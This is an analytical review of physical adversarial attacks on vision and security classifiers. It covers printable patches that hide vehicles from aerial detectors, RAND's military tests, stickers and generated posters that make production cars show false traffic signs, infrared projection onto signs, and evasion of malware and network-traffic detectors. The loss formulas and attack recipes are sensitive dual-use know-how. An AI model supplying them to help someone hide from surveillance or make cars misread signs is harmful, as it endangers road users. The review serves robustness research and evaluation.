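A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared the scan with the requested colours. The average chroma, which measures how far a colour is from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions. This percentage includes every pixel that changed at all, so a slight overall fading would be enough to produce it.

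A patch photographed from far away loses its fine detail. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the patch is 2 metres wide and has 256 by 256 pattern pixels, while each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The patch therefore spans about 36 image pixels, each of which averages a block roughly seven pattern pixels wide, and the model receives no finer detail. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, the same patch would span fewer than seven pixels. To span 36, it would have to be about 11 metres across, much wider than a lorry.

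### A loss for printable patches

An attacker can take these limits into account while she computes the patch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, do this with a loss that Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had used before them. The attacker looks for the patch P that minimises

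S + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

The target, YOLOv3, is an object detector that proposes many boxes and gives each one an objectness score from 0 to 1, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. S is the highest of these scores in the image. Lowering the highest score, whichever box has it at the time, gradually lowers all the high scores.

NPS is the non-printability score. For every pixel p of the patch, it takes the distance to the nearest colour c in a list of printable colours, and adds these distances up:

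NPS(P) = Σ min over c of |p − c|.

If the patch contains pure red, (1, 0, 0), and the closest printable colour is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), that pixel adds √0.06, or about 0.24, to the penalty for unprintable colours. Most researchers use a generic list of printable colours, but Shrestha and colleagues used colours measured on their own printer. Compared with a patch that could use the whole theoretical colour range, theirs was stronger against three of six conventional segmentation models (which label every pixel of an image) and weaker against two of four object detectors.

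TV is the total variation, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For each colour channel, with u and v as the pixel's row and column,

TV(P) = Σ √((p(u,v) − p(u+1,v))² + (p(u,v) − p(u,v+1))²).

Take a row of four grey pixels. The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) has a total variation of 3, and (1, 1, 0, 0) has a total variation of 1. A distant camera that averages neighbouring pairs records (0.5, 0.5) for the first pattern, which is plain grey, and (1, 0) for the second, which has kept its contrast. So the smoothness term also favours patterns that survive distance. (The formulas are sums, and over the 32,000 pixels of a roof patch they would swamp an objectness score that cannot exceed 1. The weights make sense only if the program averages over the pixels.)

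Woo and Lee varied the weight on the smoothness term, TV, for a patch placed around the car. In digital tests, the patch reduced objectness by only 33.18% without the term, compared with 80.79% at a weight of 1, 79.37% at 2.5 and 47.19% at 40, where the patch had become almost a single colour. Smoothing probably helps even in image files because the program shrinks the patch to fit a small car in a small image, so fine detail disappears there as well.

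None of these terms accounts for changes in viewpoint and lighting, so the attacker uses expectation over transformation. At each step of the optimisation, the program picks a photograph, applies random changes to the patch, pastes it in, and computes the gradient of the loss for that version. Over thousands of steps, this minimises the average loss across versions. Du and colleagues varied the patch's size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, shifted its brightness by up to 0.1, multiplied its contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, and added noise.

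Suppose a detector gives a car with pattern A an objectness score of 0.1 in sunlight, 0.8 in shade and 0.9 at dusk, and gives the same car with pattern B a score of 0.4 in all three conditions. An attacker who optimises for sunlight alone chooses A. An attacker who optimises for the average over the three conditions chooses B, because its average score is 0.4 and A's is 0.6. If the detector ignores scores below 0.5, B hides the car in all three conditions.

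Making one patch work across vehicles and views lowers its success rate. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 simulated frames, and each made a segmentation model miss the vehicle in its own frame. A single printable patch for all vehicles and views succeeded in 41.7% of those frames.

### Three placements, in files and outdoors

Woo and Lee assume an attacker with white-box access to the detector. They took a YOLOv3 network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on Cars Overhead With Context, a collection of more than 25,000 aerial images. They compared three placements of the patch: an A0 sheet (1,189 by 841 millimetres) on the roof; three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide; and only the strips to the left and right.

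For each placement, they computed one patch with the random changes described above and another with simulated weather added, such as snow, rain, fog or autumn colours. They also tried random patterns of the same size. Without any patch, the detector's mAP on these images of a side street was 0.562.

| Placement | Objectness reduction | with weather training | with random pattern | mAP under attack | with weather training |
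|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 53.76% | 29.06% | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 79.37% | 20.65% | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Two sides | 67.43% | 66.46% | 15.66% | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Measured by objectness, the patch around the car is the strongest attack, and weather training weakens every patch. Woo and Lee conclude that weather training is unnecessary. Measured by mAP, however, the roof patch does more damage than the patch around the car, and weather training strengthens all three patches. The two scores can disagree because mAP also depends on false boxes and on where the boxes lie. On this evidence, weather training does not reliably help, but it is too early to say that it hurts.

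The outdoor results that Woo and Lee discuss come from Du and colleagues, who printed patches and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Du and colleagues divided a car's average objectness with the patch by its average without, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On the side street, the roof patch had ratios from 0.197 to 0.343 across different cars, light and motion. They tested the patch around the car only on parked cars in sunlight, so these are the fairest comparisons:

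| Share of objectness left | Roof patch | Patch around the car |
|---|---|---|
| In image files | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Outdoors, grey car | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Outdoors, white car | 0.29 | 0.75 |

The patch around the car did best digitally but lost much of its effect when printed, while the roof patch worked about as well printed as it did digitally. A tester who had printed only the patch around the car would have badly underestimated the threat to this detector. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground depend on exact spacing and on the background. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the narrow strips may also suffer more from blur. The evidence for the change in ranking comes from two cars on one street, and a tester who had ranked the digital results by mAP would have picked the roof patch from the start.

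Results in the car park were less impressive. Roof patches left the three cars with 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 of their original scores. A car that starts at 0.9 and keeps 0.746 of it still scores 0.67, above the cut-off of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used to collect detections. In image files of the same car park, a random pattern left about 0.49, so on two of the three cars the printed patch did no better than a random pattern did digitally. The published results do not include a printed random pattern on the same roofs, which would have been the right comparison. Du and colleagues also did not print any patch that they had trained with weather, so the value of that training outdoors is still unknown.

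Shrestha and colleagues compared all their simulated patches with an unoptimised design of the same size. Most of the patches' apparent success against object detectors disappeared in this comparison. The patch with the full colour range made one detector, RetinaNet, miss 5.3% of vehicles, but the unoptimised design made it miss 3.4%. None of the patches they printed for die-cast model vehicles succeeded. Their upper bound on the true success rate is 13.3%, which is what 21 failures in a row would give at 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the attack.

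### RAND on what inside knowledge is worth

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how much of this should worry the US military. They imagined the Pentagon searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software goes through the data, and people review whatever it flags. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset.

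One experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient step. Attackers who lacked the parameters computed the step on a surrogate model.

| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and architecture | 65 | 8% |
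| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

The attacks did not get stronger at every step up RAND's scale. The scale ranks the attacker with the training data above the one with the architecture, yet the attacker with the data did one point worse. This doesn't contradict the rule that more knowledge can't hurt, because neither attacker knows everything the other does. The one-point gap may also be due to chance in how the surrogates trained.

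Keeping everything about the model secret raised its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points, but only to 18%, when guessing gets 10%. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon protect its parameters and training data, though they concede that such details gave only minor advantages in this test. The advantage may be larger elsewhere. The test used a simple network and a weak attack, and a stronger white-box attack would probably have widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues also point out that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a surrogate is easy to train. When they blurred the surrogate's training images to imitate a different sensor, the black-box attack left the model with 20% accuracy.

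They also tested a defence they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on each, and uses one of them. If somebody steals that model's parameters, the defender replaces it with another, so the attacker again has only black-box access. But each model has less data to learn from. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10% to 12% accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

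Based on these numbers and the table, shelving raises accuracy from 8% to about 11% if the parameters are stolen and lowers it by about seven points if they aren't. It therefore improves expected accuracy only if theft is more than about 70% likely and the defender notices it. This rough estimate ignores any accuracy lost on clean images. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend shelving only when a white-box attack is highly likely.

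Another defence scrambles the pixels before the model receives them. It made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues write that it works however much the attacker knows about the model. That can be true only if the scrambling stays secret, because gradients can pass through a fixed reordering of pixels, and an attacker who learns the order can use them to compute an attack.

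### The flights over the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the field test. The researchers drove a Jeep around a property in the Mojave Desert while a drone recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard network, that the team had adapted with images from satellites, aircraft or low-flying drones. The team computed the patches with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, HEART's parent, and printed the main ones on sheets of paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square.

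In image files, the large patch reduced the mAP of the detector for low drone images from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. For the detector adapted to aircraft images, also tested on image files, mAP fell from 0.45 to 0.00 with the patch and to 0.27 with the random pattern.

Both accounts of the outdoor tests report that the patches failed to hide the Jeep, but they describe the patches' effect differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the detectors up to about 100 feet, where the Jeep appeared as two objects instead of one, and had no effect from higher up. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They expected a working patch to attract false detections and suppress real ones nearby, so a Jeep split into two boxes may not have counted as a success.

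To rule out a mistake, the team photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the detector reported many objects that were not there. Pasting a patch digitally into a desert image also worked. That left lighting and scale as possible explanations, and scale seems more likely. In one digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. The change of scale outdoors was far greater. A patch 160 pixels wide in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel covers a square of ground 48 metres wide, and the printed version was about 40 times smaller.

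Zhang and colleagues infer that an enemy would need patches at least the size of a football field. That is too general a conclusion, because a sheet of A0 paper worked for Du and colleagues from 60 metres. The two teams set very different tests:

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the camera | 40 and 60 m | mostly 122 m |
| Images used to compute the patch | the same street and car park | other places, often at other scales |
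| Random changes during optimisation | size, angle, brightness, contrast, noise | size only, and for a single patch |
| Colour and smoothness terms | both | neither |
| Result | objectness fell by 25% to 80% | Jeep not hidden |

The RAND patches kept pixel values within the valid range for an image, a much weaker condition than being printable. Their failure shows that a patch from a standard toolbox is unlikely to work without preparation for the particular site and camera, but not what a well-prepared attacker could do. Du and colleagues, by contrast, gave their attacker unusual help by letting her know the detector, the place and the height of the camera. A real enemy cannot choose where a surveillance aircraft flies, and the calculation for satellite images above suggests that patches must become very large as the images become coarser.

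Hiding a vehicle from video is harder still. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch succeeded in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a real patch might hide a vehicle for a minute and then fail for a minute.

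A patch can also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) made 24 digital patches that lowered a vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises missed and false detections. He then trained another detector on ten of these patches to detect patches, and it averaged 0.68, so the camouflage was easier to find than the unprotected vehicles. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the ten in the training set. If so, an attacker with a new style of patch would have an advantage until the defender collected examples of it.

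### Radar, speech and several sensors at once

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, and works at night and through vegetation. Paint and paper have little effect on the radar image, so Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that send the radar signal back and appear as bright spots. Using reflectors also determines the type of perturbation, as with HEART's laser beam.

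A detector for military vehicles had an mAP of 0.57 on clean radar images and 0.32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with centred reflectors, its mAP recovered to 0.56. However, this test used the same reflector position as the training images, and an attacker could move the reflector to the edge of the vehicle. A stronger objection to using reflectors is that they create bright spots, which would make anyone looking at the image suspect a man-made object there.

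For intercepted signals, the researchers tried to stop software from identifying the speakers in Mandarin recordings of 100 people. They compared simple manipulations with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds computed noise too faint to hear.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

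Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks on speech are less effective than ordinary interference, even in the best case for the attacker. Their comparison does not support this, because they computed the noise to fool a speech-to-text model, and its 12-point effect on speaker recognition is a side effect. They confirmed that the attack can succeed every time on speech-to-text if the attacker has the model and can edit the audio file.

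They also sent recordings over a radio link, but static kept the software from transcribing even the unaltered ones, so they learned nothing about the attack from the test. They are less dismissive elsewhere in the report, where they describe FAKEBOB, a newer black-box attack that fooled speaker recognition through the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory trials, and warn that such attacks may be approaching practical use.

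They mainly hope to defend against printed patches with sensor fusion, which combines results from the camera, radar and intercepted speech. A patch affects only the camera. If each sensor independently misses the asset 20% of the time, a majority vote misses it 10.4% of the time. If a patch hides the asset from the camera completely, both other sensors must detect it, and the vote misses it 36% of the time. A rule that accepts a detection from any one sensor would then miss it only 4% of the time, but would raise more false alarms.

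The assumption that sensors fail independently is probably too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues cite the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, in which two of three sensor systems failed to detect a pedestrian correctly, as evidence that a majority vote can fail. They propose that the system keep a running record of each object and match new detections to it, whatever label each sensor gives. They did not build or attack such a system, so no experiment supports this part of their report.

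### Attackers who are already inside the network

Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on the image data out of their threat assessment. They reason that an enemy must break into a military network to alter pixels between the camera and the model, and that an intruder there could launch more destructive attacks. They therefore assume that a realistic enemy acts on the physical scene. Hartnett and colleagues give the same reason for studying printed patches.

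An intruder who can rewrite every frame from a closed military sensor on a drone could add faint noise that makes the detector miss a lorry, but it would be better to paint desert over the lorry in the image. Painting requires no knowledge of the detector and also hides the lorry from human analysts. It is the better option even for an intruder who avoids breaking anything in order to remain unnoticed.

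*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes ordinary cyberattacks on a system's AI components as often more practical than adversarial examples, if the attacker has network access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which concerns testing for the US Air Force, treats strong cyber defence as the first protection against many and probably most adversarial attacks. It also warns that testers cannot cover every possible way into a system.

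The argument fails for services that accept files from the public. Someone who uploads a picture to a marketplace or a social network controls every pixel of it without breaking into anything, and she can't do worse damage through the upload form. She wants people to see the forbidden content and only the filter to miss it, so faint noise suits her purpose, while painting over the content would defeat it. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed content filters and the military among the five areas most immediately exposed to attacks on AI.

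Some systems fall between these cases because they receive images from somebody else. Hartnett and colleagues mention in a footnote a system where one service collects the images and another processes them, so an attacker can add noise as the images pass between the two. Military analysts may be in this position too if they run a detector on photographs from social media, because an enemy can alter the files before posting them.

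Digital tests are useful even where only physical attacks are realistic, because they need few resources and a patch that fails in an image file is unlikely to work on a roof. Zhang and colleagues relied on them for the CIFAR-10, radar and speaker-recognition results. Success in an image file is much weaker evidence that a patch will work physically. The RAND patches, for example, could not hide one Jeep, even though they had reduced two detectors' performance almost to zero in image files.

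## Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

A car approaching a road sign takes many pictures of it at different distances. An altered sign may fool the recognition model in some pictures but not others, so the outcome also depends on how the car's software combines them.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on traffic signs uses black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed the stickers with Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). This method optimises one printable pattern over photographs of the sign from many distances and angles, and uses a mask to confine the pattern to a few areas so that it resembles graffiti. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's parameters, partly because they thought an attacker could reconstruct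 a close approximation of a car's model. They left black-box attacks as an open question.

The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves. The classifier for American signs labelled the altered stop sign a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video taken on a moving car. But the researchers had cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on average.

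No one crops the images for a car, so its software must first find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that such altered stop signs did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. RP2's developers then adapted their method, and in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), their stickers hid a stop sign from a version of YOLO in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors, from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away.

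The same work introduced the opposite attack, in which harmless-looking stickers make the detector report a stop sign where there is none. Even within a single frame, this is easier than hiding a sign. This YOLO version divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes, while making one appear requires pushing only one box above it.

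### Thirty tests on production cars

Researchers usually score these attacks by counting video frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which describes both a hiding and an appearing attack, calculates the fraction of a video's frames that fool the detector. This measures the effect on a model, and for years it was unclear how the attacks would affect commercial cars.

Wang and colleagues tested three representative attack designs from the literature on four commercial vehicle models and presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025. The designs included the detector version of RP2 and the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The researchers had no access to the cars' recognition models, so they computed the patches on surrogate models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. UC Irvine (2025), the university behind the study, describes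 it as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands.

Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Yet some attacks worked every time against one function of one system. Since 28 of the 30 rates are zero and the average is 6.67%, the other two must both be 100%.

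UC Irvine mainly told the public about the successful attacks. It said that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some cars and make non-existent signs appear to others, which could cause speeding or unintended emergency braking. That is a fair warning to makers of the affected cars, but few readers would guess from it that 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect.

### How long a detected sign stays in memory

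Wang and colleagues found that the cars use a design they call spatial memorisation, which may explain much of the gap. Once the software has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the software could detect the sign, because a single detection puts the sign in memory, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

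Suppose there are ten such moments on the way to the sign, and that they are independent. If dᵢ is the chance that the software detects a sign at moment i, the chance that the sign ends up in memory is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − d₁₀).

A hiding attack succeeds only if the detector never reports the sign, while an appearing attack needs just one report. Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment therefore succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The two probabilities add up to 100% because the detector has the same 10% chance of reporting a sign at each moment under both attacks.

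RP2's developers had expected something else. They supposed that a self-driving car would classify every few frames and take a majority vote, in which case a high share of fooled frames would be just what a hiding attacker needs. The table shows how the same two attacks fare if the software demands more than one detection before it accepts a sign:

| Detections needed, out of ten | Hiding attack (90% per moment) succeeds | Appearing attack (10% per moment) succeeds |
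|---|---|---|
| 1, as with the memory | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 6, a majority | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Raising the requirement makes it harder to plant a false sign but easier to hide a real one. No requirement in the table protects against both attacks, so the carmaker has to decide which error is worse, and that may differ between stop signs and speed limits.

Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, as it was in RAND's calculation for a vehicle filmed from the air. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the hiding attack would stay at 90% and the appearing attack would stay at 10%. The figures for real cars probably fall between these and those in the first row.

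The chance of detection also changes along the road, which an average over frames doesn't show. A pattern that hides the sign with 99% probability in nine frames and 20% in the tenth averages 91%, but it hides the sign in all ten only 18% of the time. A pattern with an 88% probability in every frame has a lower average but hides the sign in all ten 28% of the time.

RP2's laboratory results include failures of this kind. Against the second classifier, which used mostly German signs, the stickers produced the intended label from 12 of 15 positions. But at an angle of 15 degrees, the classifier still classified the sign as a stop sign, with 75% confidence from 10 feet and 90% from 15 feet. If a car's software behaved like this classifier and stored its detections, passing through either position would be enough for it to register the stop sign.

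Wang and colleagues propose metrics that account for the memory. A hiding attack succeeds only if it keeps the sign out of memory the whole time the car approaches, while an appearing attack succeeds as soon as it puts a false sign into memory. Under these metrics, some published attacks succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access to the model.

The attacks on cars could have failed for two reasons. The patches might not have transferred from the surrogates to the cars' own models, or they might have transferred and then failed because of the memory. The white-box attack didn't depend on transfer, so its low score means that memory alone can defeat an attack that looks strong on individual frames. But memory can't explain every failure on the road, because it helps appearing attacks. Where one of those failed, the more likely cause is poor transfer or an undisclosed check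 in the car.

### A false speed limit on two dashboards

If memory favours appearing attacks, one that transfers well should work on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, DiffSign, which produces posters meant to look like street art or a logo that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. The attacker can hang the poster on a billboard or the back of a van, without touching any real sign.

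DiffSign does not adjust pixels one by one. It starts from Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a text prompt into a picture, and a prompt for something like a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. The program pastes the picture into a street scene, runs a detector on it, and adjusts the inputs of the picture generator to reduce a loss with two parts. One is the average, over the boxes that best overlap the poster, of

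max(0, T − s)²,

where s is the box's score for the target sign and T is the detection threshold. With T at 0.5, a box that scores 0.3 adds 0.04, and a box above the threshold adds nothing. The other part keeps the picture close to the description of the ghost. Without it the attack on the stop sign was slightly more successful, but the word "STOP" often crept back into the picture, and a sign that people can read as a stop sign is no longer an adversarial example.

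The researchers used a version of YOLO as the surrogate and printed the resulting images as posters 60 centimetres square. Outdoors, the surrogate classified the 5 km/h poster as a 5 km/h speed limit sign in at least 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The stop sign poster succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

They then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. The targets were the 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" sign, since one of the cars did not recognise stop signs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs. After each run, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next run.

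This is a strong result for a black-box physical attack. Ma and colleagues also compared the attacks digitally on eight detectors. The appearing patch from *Seeing isn't Believing* fooled its own surrogate in 98.6% of cases but the seven other detectors in only 5.4% on average, while DiffSign averaged 82.8% on the seven detectors other than its surrogate. This fits the earlier failures, since an old patch that fails on most public detectors was unlikely to fool an unknown one in a car. However, Ma and colleagues tested only two cars with two kinds of sign, on a sunny afternoon, and did not try to hide a real sign.

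An attacker can achieve both goals more simply, by putting up a convincing copy of a 5 km/h sign to slow cars down or throwing a bag over a stop sign to hide it throughout every approach. Adversarial patterns are therefore worth the trouble only if people don't notice them. When Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, only 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, but only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. So most people would not take the posters for traffic signs, though many would find them odd.

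Ma and colleagues tested three defences that look for suspicious patches, and the attack still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The defence that lowered it to 44% also reduced the detection of genuine signs to 4%. Their more promising suggestion is to make detectors give more weight to text, so that an attacker would have to include the word that helps people recognise the poster as a stop sign. When the researchers removed the text from their stop sign design, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, while the detector reported one in 82% of images. Removing the usual shape or colour lowered the detection rate more.

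### From a recognised sign to a moving car

A car may show a false sign on its dashboard without braking for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a driving simulator, where a complete driving system responded to each patch. The car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten trials and for none of the older appearing attacks. The older patches fooled the detector only at close range, too late to make the car stop. In an outdoor comparison, the patch from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only from about 15 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.1 seconds, while DiffSign worked from 30 metres.

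This qualifies the rule that an appearing attack has to succeed only once. One detection may be enough to put a sign on the display, but an attacker who wants the car to brake needs that detection to come early. It also suggests that a "detection moment" in a real car requires more than detection in a single frame. If one frame were enough, a patch that fooled the detector in 0.5% of frames would have a 39% chance of registering at least once in 100 independent frames, and cars would repeatedly detect false signs in advertisements and shop fronts.

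Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. In another experiment it cites, patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane keeping steers continuously from camera images, so the system may have less chance to correct an error there than a missed sign, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

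Research on commercial hardware doesn't always test the commercial software. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles disturb object detectors, used video from commercial driver-assistance systems but analysed it with four common detectors. The paper notes that its findings still need to be checked on Tesla's detectors, and the results of Wang and colleagues make that check look essential.

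A newer attack uses a perturbation that people cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shine an infrared torch through a printed transparent film onto a sign. Many car cameras lack an infrared filter, so they record the pattern. The equipment costs less than $50 and fits in a box that an attacker could hide behind a bush. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% against recognition models, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla.

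These attacks mainly try to make a model read one sign as another, for example a stop sign as a speed limit. If the car stores the signs it detects, the false speed limit has to register only once, but the real stop sign must never register. The attack therefore has to succeed at every moment, just as a hiding attack does. If it fails even once, the car may have both signs in memory, and the outcome then depends on how its maker designed it to resolve such conflicts.

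### Two attacks in one cell

A patch that hides a stop sign and a poster that imitates a speed limit fall in the same cell of the grid, because the axes leave out the attacker's goal. In the ten-moment example, the hiding patch is nine times as likely as the appearing one to fool the model at any given moment, but only about half as likely to fool the car. Under a majority vote, it would be far more likely to fool the car. A tester therefore needs to know how the software uses the model's output to tell which goal is easier, and the axes don't include that information.

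An attacker may know the detector but not the software around it, as with the JPEG compression in the drone tutorial. An attacker who didn't know about the memory would probably optimise the average over many views, as RP2 does. One who did, and wanted to hide a sign, would improve the pattern for the view where it is weakest, even if that lowered the average.

Black-box access to a car is also limited. Zimmer and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the classifier's scores, perhaps through a debug interface, and note that a car's owner can watch the dashboard to see how the car reads an altered sign. The dashboard shows at most a label, and only after the system has applied its memory. The label-only attack HopSkipJump needs about 24,000 queries per image, which on a car would mean that many altered signs and as many drives past them. Transferring an attack from a surrogate model is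 much more practical, which is why both studies of production cars used this method.

A test on a car should treat each complete approach as one trial, with the car's memory cleared beforehand. Testers should state whether the attack was meant to hide a sign, create one or change its meaning, and whether success means a wrong display or a wrong manoeuvre. They should also report results separately for each car and function, because an average of 6.67% could suggest a small risk to every car.

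## Network traffic and malware, where realisable does not mean physical

In detectors for malicious software and hostile network traffic, software first reduces each program or connection to a list of numbers for the model, much as a car's camera turns a sign into pixels. An attacker who wants to change those numbers has to change the program or traffic they describe.

### Feature space and problem space

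*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible feature lists the feature space, and the set of actual objects, such as apps or traffic, the problem space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features φ(z). A feature-space attack adds a perturbation directly to the feature list. A problem-space attack transforms the object into T(z), so the model receives φ(T(z)) as input.

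The sender of an uploaded photograph can set each pixel to any value that the file format permits, so most changes to the model's input features can be made in the file itself. Changing the features of software or traffic can be much harder, because the mapping from the original object to its features has no gradient and cannot be inverted. Many different programs share the same features, and many lists of features do not correspond to any program.

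A flow record summarises the packets of one connection. For example, a malicious flow might have 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, giving a mean packet size of 600 bytes. A toy detector flags a flow if half its packet count plus a hundredth of its mean packet size in bytes exceeds 10.5.

| Record | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Score | Could traffic have these features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
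| Original | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 0.5, flagged | yes |
| Mean changed alone | 10 | 6,000 | 500 | −0.5, passed | no, since 10 × 500 is 5,000 |
| Same bytes in more packets | 12 | 6,000 | 500 | 0.5, flagged | yes |
| Fewer bytes in the same packets | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | −0.5, passed | yes, but 1,000 bytes are missing |

The attack in the second row fools the model with a record that no traffic can produce. The third row has the intended mean, but the extra packets raise the score by exactly as much as the smaller mean lowers it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. The fourth row passes the detector, and whether it is an attack depends on what the missing bytes did. (The table ignores packet headers, which would add to the total in the third row.)

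Real data sets contain identities of this kind. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) uses data on botnets, which are groups of infected computers under one attacker's control. In this data, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of the paper's PGD examples satisfied the constraints on the data, because PGD follows the gradient for each feature and does not enforce relationships between features.

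### What a working attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a problem-space attack:

- *Available transformations.* The attacker can make only certain changes. She may be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any.
- *Preserved semantics.* The altered object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the attacker chooses a set of tests that both versions must pass.
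- *Plausibility.* The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing.* The change must survive whatever the defender does before the model reads the object, such as deleting code that never runs.

Their formula for the last condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because it requires preprocessing to leave the altered object completely unchanged. JPEG compression, for example, slightly changes nearly every image, but an attack still works if the model still gives the compressed image the wrong label.

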